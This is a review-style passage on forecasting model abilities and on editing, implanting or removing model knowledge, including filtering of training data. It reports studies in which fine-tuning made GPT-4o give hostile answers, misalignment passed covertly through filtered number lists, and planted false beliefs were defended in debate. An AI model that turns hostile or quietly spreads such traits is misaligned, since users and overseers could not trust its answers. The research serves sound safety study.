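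Real text fits the model less well. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on single tokens, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions depend on many quanta, but concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also tried to find quanta by grouping tokens that would change the weights of a small Pythia model in similar ways. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the scaling law implies, but the measurement uncertainty was at least 0.2. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives power-law subtasks from more basic assumptions about data, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel, which weakens the link to sudden abilities.

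### Are the jumps real?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper collected dozens of cases, including a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, later passed the test at 540 billion weights, so GPT-3's failure had misled its developers about what a larger model would do.

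Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), attributed many of the jumps to the metrics researchers used. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right independently with probability *p*. Then it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. In the hypothetical models below, the loss per digit falls smoothly, by a factor of √10 for every tenfold increase in size.

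| Weights | Chance of a correct digit | Average wrong digits | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 10 billion | 60% | 2.0 | 8% |
| 100 billion | 85% | 0.7 | 45% |
| 1,000 billion | 95% | 0.2 | 78% |

With 100 test questions, the smallest model would probably score zero, and the ability would seem to appear from nowhere.

GPT-3 models behaved much like this on multiplication and addition. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the claimed cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, involved one of two all-or-nothing scores, which required either an exact match or the right choice from a list.

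Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on six such tasks improved while accuracy was still flat, but they pointed out that this did not help predict when accuracy would rise.

Scoring methods do not explain every jump in performance. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. At equal loss, large and small models performed about equally well on 12 tests. On eight, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, this threshold remained even when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer, which can change continuously.

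A second continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to all the options. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers, so a smooth curve can be as misleading as a sudden one. On questions with four options, a model that switches from putting all its confidence in a random option to giving each option a quarter improves its average score from 1.5 to 0.75, but it is still right only a quarter of the time.

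*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, jump at the same time during the training of small models. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some but not all reported cases of emergence.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure changes smoothly. The answer matters less for forecasting than it may seem, because a forecaster still has to know in advance which measure will be smooth and what value of it corresponds to a usable ability. For example, code that is 95 per cent correct may still fail to run.

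### Predicting when an ability will appear

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get information from models that still fail a test. Fine-tuning a model on the task makes the ability appear at a higher pretraining loss, which means in a weaker model, and more fine-tuning examples shift this point further. They describe performance as

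performance = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's pretraining loss and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. Performance stays at B until the loss falls below the threshold E(D), and then rises with slope A. The threshold follows what they call an emergence law,

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C.

One way to forecast an ability is to fine-tune saved checkpoints of a model on different amounts of data, fit a curve to the results, and extend it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This predicts the loss at which a model will have the ability without fine-tuning.

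For the main test, they fitted the law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-weight OpenLLaMA model and compared its forecasts with the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true threshold. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked.

| Test | How much more computation the first successful models used |
|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.3 times |
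| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The method therefore works, but only a short way ahead. A tolerance of 0.1 is also fairly generous. By the researchers' conversion, a loss difference of 0.15 separates the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 from a hypothetical version with 325 billion weights. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, probably because of noise. The larger models already existed, so the researchers could check different versions of the method against known answers.

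Snell and colleagues made one forecast without a known answer, for APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which all three Llama 2 models failed almost completely. Using the emergence law, they put the threshold at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require training a model of that size on the same data. They do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change that pretraining would eventually have made or brings out something the model has already learned.

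### Predicting which passages a model will memorise

Predicting whether a model will memorise a particular passage is a narrower problem, which matters in practice when the training data contain personal information. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) counted a passage as memorised if a model that was given the first 32 tokens reproduced the next 32 exactly. They used smaller Pythia models and early checkpoints of the largest, which has 12 billion weights, to predict what the largest model would have memorised by the end of training.

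In the table below, precision is the share of predicted passages that the finished model memorised. Recall is the share of memorised passages that were predicted. Compute is given relative to training the full model, on the usual assumption that it is proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens.

| Predictor | Cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, 70 million weights | 0.6% | 0.96 | 0.20 |
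| Finished model, 1.4 billion weights | 12% | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Finished model, 6.9 billion weights | 58% | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Largest model, early checkpoint | 16% | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Largest model, late checkpoint | 86% | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Recall matters most here because a miss means paying for a full model that can leak someone's data, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run. For every 1,000 passages the large model memorises, predictions from the model with 1.4 billion weights miss 446. Recall reaches 0.9 only after most of the money has been spent, and Biderman and colleagues called their results largely negative.

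The 2023 study assumed that a passage's position in the training data makes no difference. In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues cite later work that found models memorise most readily 10 to 20 per cent of the way through training, although they have more unused capacity earlier. Other work found that memorisation rises sharply at the end. Predicting which passages a model will memorise remains an open problem.

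### A signal in the activations

The forecasts so far relied on a test of the ability or passage in question. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a signal that needs no labels or tests. A second, passive model sorts the network's activations into clusters without affecting the network. Each cluster has a centre, and all clusters have the same assumed width, with variance 1/β. If the assumed width is large, the best fit puts every centre at the overall average. The centres begin to move apart when β exceeds

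β_c = 1/λ_max,

where λ_max is the variance of the activations in the direction in which they vary most. If that variance is 4, β_c is 0.25. Yang treats the moment when β passes β_c as the point at which the network's activations first allow a division into concepts. Just after it, the distance ε between the centres follows

dε/dt = (β − β_c)ε − αε³ + noise,

so the distance grows slowly from almost nothing, then faster, and finally levels off.

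Yang tracked the ratio β/β_c in small transformers learning modular addition. The ratio passed 1 within 60 steps in all 15 runs, thousands of steps before most of the networks generalised. Networks with weaker weight decay took longer to generalise. They needed about 8,900 steps at the strongest setting and 147,000 at a tenth of it, and between those settings the time followed a power law in weight decay with an exponent of −1.23.

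The crossing alone predicts little, because it came equally early in the three runs without weight decay, which did not generalise. The useful forecast comes from the power law, which Yang fitted to the same runs and describes as an empirical finding rather than a consequence of the theory. The runs without weight decay lasted only 50,000 steps. Networks with the weakest nonzero weight decay took nearly three times that long to generalise, so those without it might also have generalised with more training.

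Yang trained sparse autoencoders with 2,048 features on a middle layer of a finished Pythia model and measured how consistently each feature responded to one part of speech, such as nouns. For the tenth of features that scored highest after 5 per cent of the autoencoders' training, an average of 82 per cent of the tokens that activated them most strongly at the end belonged to a single part of speech. The figure was 47 per cent for the lowest-scoring tenth and 22 per cent for randomly chosen tokens. Early and final rankings had a correlation of 0.41 over three seeds, so early scores help predict the final ranking but leave much of it undecided. These results concern only how the autoencoders learn, because the language model was already trained.

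Yang tested the ratio as an early warning by disturbing the training of an image network in several ways. In two cases, the ratio departed from its normal course at the second pass through the data, about eight passes before cluster quality did. One of those networks ended up much worse than normal and the other much better, so an engineer cannot tell from a departure alone whether to stop the run. Yang ran each condition once and chose the thresholds afterwards.

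### Changes that nobody was testing for

All these methods require someone to choose what to look for, or at least to recognise it afterwards. Two results from 2025 show how far training can change a model in ways its data do not suggest.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions that they had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent.

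In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the same flawed code had almost no such effect. So the apparent intention behind the answers mattered, not just the code. One possible explanation is that a single general change, towards the character of someone who would harm a user, reduces the loss on all 6,000 examples, much as treating "City 50337" as Paris would have reduced it for thousands of distances. Before publication, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising each of a list of possible results would be, and the researchers rated the actual findings as highly surprising.

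Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered an even less visible route, which they called subliminal learning. They told GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out every answer that contained anything but numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before fine-tuning. In another experiment, the teacher was a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent of open-ended questions.

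The transfer usually failed when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers did not carry a hidden message that any reader could decode. A short calculation shows why shared weights matter. Let both models start from the same weights, and let further training move the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. If the table J lists how strongly each output depends on each weight at the start, the teacher's outputs change by about JΔ_T. A student that takes one small gradient step to imitate those outputs changes its weights by

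Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T,  so that  Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0,

where η is the step size. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs it imitates. If the teacher's change came from a gradient step towards liking owls, the student's step cannot make it like owls less, at least to a first approximation. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind. It covers one small step and a teacher with changed weights, and in the owl experiment the teacher had only a prompt, so the theorem does not predict the size of the effect. According to Barez and colleagues, later work traced the transfer to a small set of tokens and found that it depends on the early layers.

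Someone who read the number lists would have no reason to predict that the model would come to like owls. Checking every line of the training data is therefore not enough to rule out unwanted changes.

### Screening data before training

A model's activations can give some warning. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues started from a description of a character trait, such as malice, flattery or a tendency to invent facts. An automated procedure wrote instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, and collected the model's answers under both. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers:

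v = average(h with the trait) − average(h without it).

The researchers fine-tuned two open models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on datasets that either openly encouraged a trait or contained mistakes in a narrow field such as mathematics or medicine. The further fine-tuning moved a model's activations along a trait's vector, the more strongly the model tended to display that trait afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

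To forecast the effect of training, they compared each answer in a dataset with the answer the unmodified model would have given to the same question. If the dataset's answers lie further along the vector for flattery than the model's own, training on them should make the model flatter more. This difference predicted the later change for whole datasets. It also identified individual examples likely to cause such a change, including some in real conversations that a language model screening the text had not flagged.

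The same vector can limit the change. Chen and colleagues added it to the activations during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait, the weights no longer had to move in that direction to fit the data. The models acquired less of the trait and generally kept more of their other abilities than when the researchers subtracted the vector after training.

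This forecast is better than most because the measurement comes before the training it predicts, but someone still has to name the trait to measure. The vector for malice would not have been an obvious choice for insecure code until Betley and colleagues published their result, and few developers would have thought to check for a preference for owls.

### What a fair test would require

Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all evidence for early warnings is retrospective. Researchers typically start with a finished network and search its saved checkpoints for a quantity that changed before the ability appeared. The progress measures for grokking and the evidence on the local learning coefficient are examples. Because there are hundreds of possible quantities and researchers already know when the ability appeared, some quantities will fit by chance.

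Forecasts about the behaviour of an existing model are easier to check. Barez and colleagues describe a method that measures how readily the worst prompts in a small sample produce a harmful answer, then extrapolates the risk to up to 1,000 times more prompts. But that model has already been trained, so the method doesn't predict what the next one will learn.

To test a training forecast fairly, forecasters would record before the run the quantity they will watch, the level that counts as a warning, and the ability they expect, with a date and a probability. They would also have to apply the same rule to runs in which the ability never appears, since a signal that also appears in those runs is useless, as the early crossing in Yang's experiment was. They would need several seeds because a few runs diverge from the rest for no obvious reason. The forecast should also beat a simple baseline,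 such as extending the loss curve and reading off the score that earlier models had at that loss. For dangerous knowledge or private data, the forecast's score should penalise misses more than false alarms.

Even then, the test would cover only abilities that someone had listed. To catch changes like the one in GPT-4o, a separate team that hasn't seen the forecast could question the finished model on subjects unrelated to its training data and report whatever differs from the previous version. The share of those differences that the forecasters had predicted would measure how much they can foresee.

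## Attempts to change or limit what a model knows

A developer who cannot predict what a model will learn can still try to correct it afterwards, or to keep a subject out of it from the start. Programs with hand-written knowledge set the standard for such changes because, as in the semantic network of birds, changing one entry changes every answer derived from it and no others. If someone changes the footballer Lionel Messi's club from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, such a program also updates the league and country he plays in but keeps his date of birth. Methods for changing a neural network's knowledge rarely achieve all of this.

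### Finding a fact and rewriting it

The best-known editing method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Its designers first looked for the place where a model recalls a fact, using a procedure called causal tracing:

1. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and recorded all its activations.
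2. They ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that it usually lost the answer.
3. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the recorded activations at one place in the network.

The effect of a place is the probability it recovers:

P(Seattle | noise, activations restored) − P(Seattle | noise).

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Restoring the vector in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of these points. At that token, the feed-forward blocks had effects of up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. This fits the recall circuit described earlier, in which feed-forward layers work like a lookup table.

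ROME then changes one weight matrix, W, in one of these blocks. The matrix turns the activations *k* of the block's neurons into the vector Wk, which the block adds to the token's representation. ROME treats *k* as a key that identifies the subject and Wk as the information stored under it. To find the key k* for the Space Needle, it averages the activations at the end of the name over 50 random openings. It then searches for a vector v* that would make the model answer "Paris", say, without much changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". Finally, it replaces W with

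W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*),

where C records which directions keys typically use, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. The added matrix is the product of one column and one row, which mathematicians call rank one.

The formula also determines how much an edit affects other subjects. A subject with key *k* receives the fraction (k*ᵀC⁻¹k)/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*) of the change. For example, let k* be (1, 1), and let existing keys vary four times as much along the first coordinate as along the second, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. A subject with the key (1, 0) receives 20 per cent of the change, and one with the key (0, 1) receives 80 per cent. Without C, both would receive half. The edit therefore has less effect along directions in which existing keys vary more, but a subject is unaffected only if k*ᵀC⁻¹k is zero.

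Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, such as the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL as percentages of test prompts.

| | New answer preferred | Preferred in other wordings | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

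After the edit, the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it did not describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor. The scores are lenient, though, because the new answer counts as "preferred" whenever the model gives it a higher probability than the old one. Edits also work in only one direction, in line with the reversal curse. Changing the model's answer about where the Space Needle is does not change its answer about Seattle's landmark, which needs a separate edit.

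### Where a fact is and where an edit works

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this by tracing 652 individual facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and editing each one at several layers. If facts are best edited where they are stored, edits should work better at layers with a strong tracing effect.

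The tracing results did not predict how well edits would work. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. ROME could still rewrite many facts that appeared to be stored outside the layers that editing methods usually change. The results were much the same for erasing or strengthening a fact, where location might seem to matter more.

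Hase and colleagues suggest that, because every layer adds to the same vector, a strong enough addition at one layer can override what several others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A successful edit is not evidence that the edited weights stored the old fact. Causal tracing still correctly identified the last token of the subject's name as a good position for an edit, and it may also correctly show where information flows.

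### Consequences that do not follow

In the hand-written program, changing Messi's club also changes his league. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits to language models also carry over to related facts. They wrote logical rules for 54 relations to work out which other facts each edit should change and which it should leave alone. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, that person should also become a sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson", and Prince's mother should stay the same. They counted only successful edits, and only questions whose original answers the model had known.

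Average scores for the editing methods ranged from 38 to 66 per cent. The edits carried over well to a subject's other names but poorly to logical consequences, where ROME scored 26.5 per cent on GPT-2 XL. In most failures, the model replied with something like "unknown", named the wrong person or produced unrelated text, rather than giving the old answer.

Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than editing the weights. On a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, it beat the editing method ROME by 29 percentage points on average. The model could therefore often draw the right conclusion from a fact in its prompt, but editing its weights to include the fact did not lead it to do so.

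*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) offers a reason. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the loss for two facts, meaning the lists of slopes with respect to every weight. A small training step of size η that teaches the first fact changes the weights by −ηg₁, and so changes the loss on the second by about

−η g₁ · g₂.

An edit to one fact also makes a second fact more probable if the gradients for the two facts point in similar directions, whether or not the second follows from the first. The paper found that the cosine between the gradients strongly indicates whether an edit will spread. Because the spread depends on overlap in the weights, rather than on rules as in a hand-written program, an edit can strengthen a logically unrelated or even contradictory fact while leaving a real consequence unchanged.

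*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) used rules extracted automatically from a database and found a similar gap, with differences of up to 24 per cent between performance on edited facts and on facts that should follow from them. This adds little to the earlier evidence, because the models were versions of GPT-2 and ROME never scored above about 16 out of 100 even on direct questions. One of the rules used as an illustration, that married people share a citizenship, is also only usually true.

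### Editing in 2025 and 2026

Direct questions were harder than early tests suggested. Those tests often used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks each next prediction. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with the wrong first name, it still receives "Horacio" before predicting "Coppola". Many tests also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, which hid anything false the model would have added.

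In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edited models by letting them answer freely. They applied six editing methods to questions that Llama 2 7B had got wrong. The average success rate was 38.5 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent under the usual tests. ROME's success rate was 58.5 per cent, while that of GRACE, a newer method with nearly perfect reported scores, was 1.2 per cent. When the researchers made 1,000 edits one after another, as a company would need to do to keep a model up to date, average success fell to about 10 per cent.

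Some of these problems have since become smaller. According to Barez and colleagues, newer methods such as AlphaEdit and CrispEdit have largely reduced the damage that edits do to a model's other abilities. Current models also make better use of an edited fact. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied four older methods to several chat models, then asked questions that required combining the edited fact with another fact. Qwen3.5-9B scored 6.4 out of 100 before the edits and 65.8 after being edited with ROME. About 57 per cent of its answers after editing received full marks and 24 per cent received none.

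The improvement came mostly from reasoning. In 81 per cent of the correct answers analysed, the edited model wrote down the intermediate fact before using it. A model that works this way comes closer to the hand-written program, because one changed fact can support many conclusions if the model retrieves it first. The same edits still looked poor in the older format, which required the model to complete a sentence at once.

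The edits were still imprecise. When Ye and colleagues asked about a different property of an edited subject, Qwen3.5-9B ranked the newly inserted answer above the correct one in 67 per cent of cases. A sentence saying that Curie's field is medicine fits the intended rule and the rule "whenever Curie comes up, answer medicine" equally well. Which rule the network learns depends on details of the method. In MEMIT, an extension of ROME that edits many facts at once, lowering one step size from 0.5 to 0.01 worked better than a set of constraints that other researchers had designed to prevent this error.

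### Implanting a belief with documents

Another way to change a fact is to train the model on many texts that take the new version for granted, imitating how it learned the original. Slocum, Minder and colleagues call this synthetic document finetuning in *Believe It or Not* (2025). For each of 24 false facts, a language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents consistent with it. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model tended to mention the false fact in unrelated answers. For comparison, they also used AlphaEdit and the most convincing of 20 prompts.

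The researchers used three kinds of test to define how deeply the model "believed" each claim. One false claim was that cakes normally bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F.

- **Use in other tasks.** The model might have to program a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, without any mention of the claim.
- **Resistance to pressure.** The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text containing the claim, or had another model argue against the claim over four turns.
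- **Internal representation.** Probes trained to separate true statements from false ones classified the new claim and the old one.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Prompted models applied the claims in other tasks but often gave them up under pressure. For most facts, the models trained on documents applied the claims well and held to them under pressure. They programmed the oven with the wrong temperature, and some tried to convince their opponent in the debate. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the false beliefs.

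The method worked much less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to treat gravity as weakening with the *cube* of distance used this law in physics problems, but correctly labelled it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The new law had replaced the old one only for some questions.

Ordinary truth probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and looked for any direction in its activations that separated the false claims from the true ones. They found a direction that worked for most false claims but not for the most plausible ones, such as invented recent events. It partly responded to how normal a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so it may not measure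 disbelief.

Variety in the documents mattered for these results, as it did in the experiments with invented biographies. A variant of the method trains a model to accept whatever facts appear under a special tag in its prompt, so new facts need no separate training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, a study from November 2026, found that this works better than an ordinary prompt, but that the model abandons the belief when a user keeps objecting.

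### Suppression instead of removal

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model without replacing it. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model to keep its activations the same on harmless text but shift them at right angles to their original direction on text about the unwanted subject. The model then stops giving useful answers on that subject, and ordinary tests no longer detect the knowledge.

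Attempts to remove an ability from a trained model usually only suppress it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a series of studies in which modest efforts restored supposedly lost abilities far more quickly than a model could have learned them from nothing. It quotes earlier work that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) concludes from similar evidence that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has it.

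The training objective helps explain this because it rewards a change in outputs or activations, which a small change to the model that blocks access to the knowledge can produce as well as a large one that erases it. A demanding test would therefore compare how quickly the treated model and a model that never encountered the subject learn it. If the treated model learns much faster, it had retained some of the knowledge.

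Suppression can still be useful when a company keeps the weights on its own servers and monitors how people use the model. It offers much less protection once anyone can download the weights and modify them.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Filtering the pretraining data keeps a model from learning a subject in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with documents related to biological threats and some without. A language model compiled a list of suspicious terms, and the stronger filter removed every document containing at least two of them, which was 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a classifier rechecked flagged documents during the final stage of training so that harmless biology could stay in. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the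 computation used for training.

The filtered models did poorly on a test of the unwanted knowledge and showed no measurable loss in other abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the removed subject. This was more than ten times as much training as the best methods applied after training could withstand. But a filtered model could still use the information if it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences worked in every test.

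These models were small by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the four-choice test questions correctly, compared with a quarter by guessing. The experiment therefore does not show what a much more capable model could work out from the text left after filtering.

Removing whole documents also wastes useful text and misses short passages. GPT-2 learned some French although its developers had kept only English documents, because some of those documents contained French phrases. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered single tokens. A classifier marks each token as wanted (m_t = 1) or unwanted (m_t = 0), and training minimises

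−Σ_t m_t log p(x_t | earlier tokens),

so the model never practises predicting an unwanted token. In a stricter version, a neutral placeholder also replaces these tokens in the input, so the model cannot learn from them as context.

Researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They measured success by how much computation an ordinary training run would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, it would need 1/7,000 of the computation actually used, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were filtered. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, and answered ordinary health questions correctly about a tenth as often as unfiltered models.

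Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for larger systems. But stricter filtering also made the models worse at predicting biology texts, though token filtering did less harm than document filtering for the same loss of medical knowledge. Errors in the labels made filtering less effective. Medicine is also a broad subject with a distinctive vocabulary, so it may be easier for a classifier to recognise than a narrow set of dangerous details. Training data can also imply a fact that no sentence in it states, as the model that identified Paris from distances showed.

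In this experiment, after training to refuse medical questions, the filtered models generalised the refusals better than the unfiltered one. One might have expected the opposite, because a model that doesn't recognise a dangerous subject might be unable to refuse requests about it.

### Confining a subject to chosen weights

Filtering requires a decision before training, and a developer who later wants a version with the removed knowledge has to train another model. Gradient routing could avoid this. During training, each weight *w* changes by

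Δw = −ε · m_w(x) · ∂E/∂w,

where E is the loss and m_w(x) is 1 if the weight may learn from example *x* and 0 otherwise. By choosing these values, developers can make text about medicine, for instance, change only a reserved group of weights. After training, they can delete that group for the public and keep it for hospitals.

Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed the method in 2024. In 2025 Igor Shilov and colleagues developed a variant and tested it by removing knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Rathi and Radford point out that the method's main potential advantage over filtering is that it may tolerate incomplete labels. Once the reserved weights can predict medical text, they also reduce the error on unlabelled medical passages, so the other weights learn less from those passages. The published tests used models with fewer than a billion weights, so it is uncertain whether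 the separation would hold in a large model, where medicine shares many concepts with other subjects.

### Deleting some data changes what the model memorises from the rest

Removing data can also affect knowledge unrelated to the removed text. In a 2025 study of requests to delete personal details, Jaydeep Borkar and colleagues removed some people's data and retrained the model, which then memorised details of other people that it had not memorised before. These people may have no connection to those whose data was removed, whereas the ripple effects of editing involve logically related facts that fail to change.

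Deleting one person's data from a model's training set can expose other people's data, which doesn't happen when a record is deleted from a database. A developer who deletes training data at one person's request therefore has to test the new model for everyone else's data as well, and a second round of deletions could have the same effect.

The table compares the methods. All of them have further costs in engineering and testing.

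| Method | When | What changes | Evidence of removal | Collateral loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one editing | After training | One weight matrix | Weak: the new answer overrides the old one, and consequences often fail to follow | Wrong answers about other properties of the subject; damage builds up over many edits |
| Synthetic documents | After training | Weights throughout the model, through fine-tuning | Good for plausible claims, poor for absurd ones | Unprompted mentions of the new fact, unless ordinary text is mixed in |
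| Unlearning | After training | Weights or activations for the subject | Weak: usually suppression | Varies; some loss of nearby knowledge |
| Document filtering | Before training | Up to 9 per cent of documents | Strong at 6.9 billion weights, except for information in the prompt | None measured in general abilities |
| Token filtering | Before or during training | Single tokens | Strong up to 1.8 billion weights | Some loss in closely related subjects |
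| Gradient routing | During training | Which weights learn from which text | Promising in small models | Depends on how much the subject shares with others |

### What an intervention reveals about storage

A successful edit shows that the changed weights can control the model's answer. To show that those weights contained the fact, a researcher would have to disable them and find that the model could no longer recall the fact in any wording but could still recall similar facts. Even this test can mislead, because facts are often spread over many related neurons, and those left intact may be enough for the model to recall the fact.

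A failed edit is harder to interpret, because the model may have other copies of the fact or other routes to it, or the method may have been badly tuned, as the effect of one step size in MEMIT suggests. A partial failure is more informative. If a model gives the new answer to a direct question but the old one to a question that depends on it, the two answers cannot both come from a single stored entry, at least when the model doesn't reason first. The failures of unlearning support the same conclusion, because they show that a model can lose the ability to state something without losing what it learned.

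Successful filtering is strong evidence about where knowledge comes from, because the models being compared differ only in their training data, but it doesn't show where a network would have stored that knowledge. Gradient routing tests this most directly. If deleting the reserved weights removes a model's knowledge of a subject, then where a network stores that knowledge depends partly on which weights the developers allowed to be updated when training on the subject.
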